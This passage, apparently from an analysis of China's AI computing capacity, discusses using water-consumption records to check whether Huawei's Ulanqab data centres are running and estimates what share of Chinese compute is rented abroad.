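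Water records could test whether the chips are running. Cooling towers that continuously removed 170 MW of heat by evaporation would use about 2.2 million cubic meters of water a year. The true figure for a busy campus would be lower, because air-cooled chillers on the same roofs use no water and cold weather reduces evaporation. ABC Color, citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that all of Ulanqab's data centers together used 1.54 million cubic meters in 2025. Monthly figures for Huawei's campus would show whether its water use rose when Epoch believes each building started operating.

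Even a complete list of sites in China would not measure all the computing that Chinese companies can use, because they also rent accelerators in other countries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that renting abroad provides roughly a fifth of China's supply. ChinaTalk's April estimate, made before it built a new model, was more than a third. Satellite images of sites in China can't show which figure is more accurate, because the rented chips are in data centers abroad, many of them in Southeast Asia.
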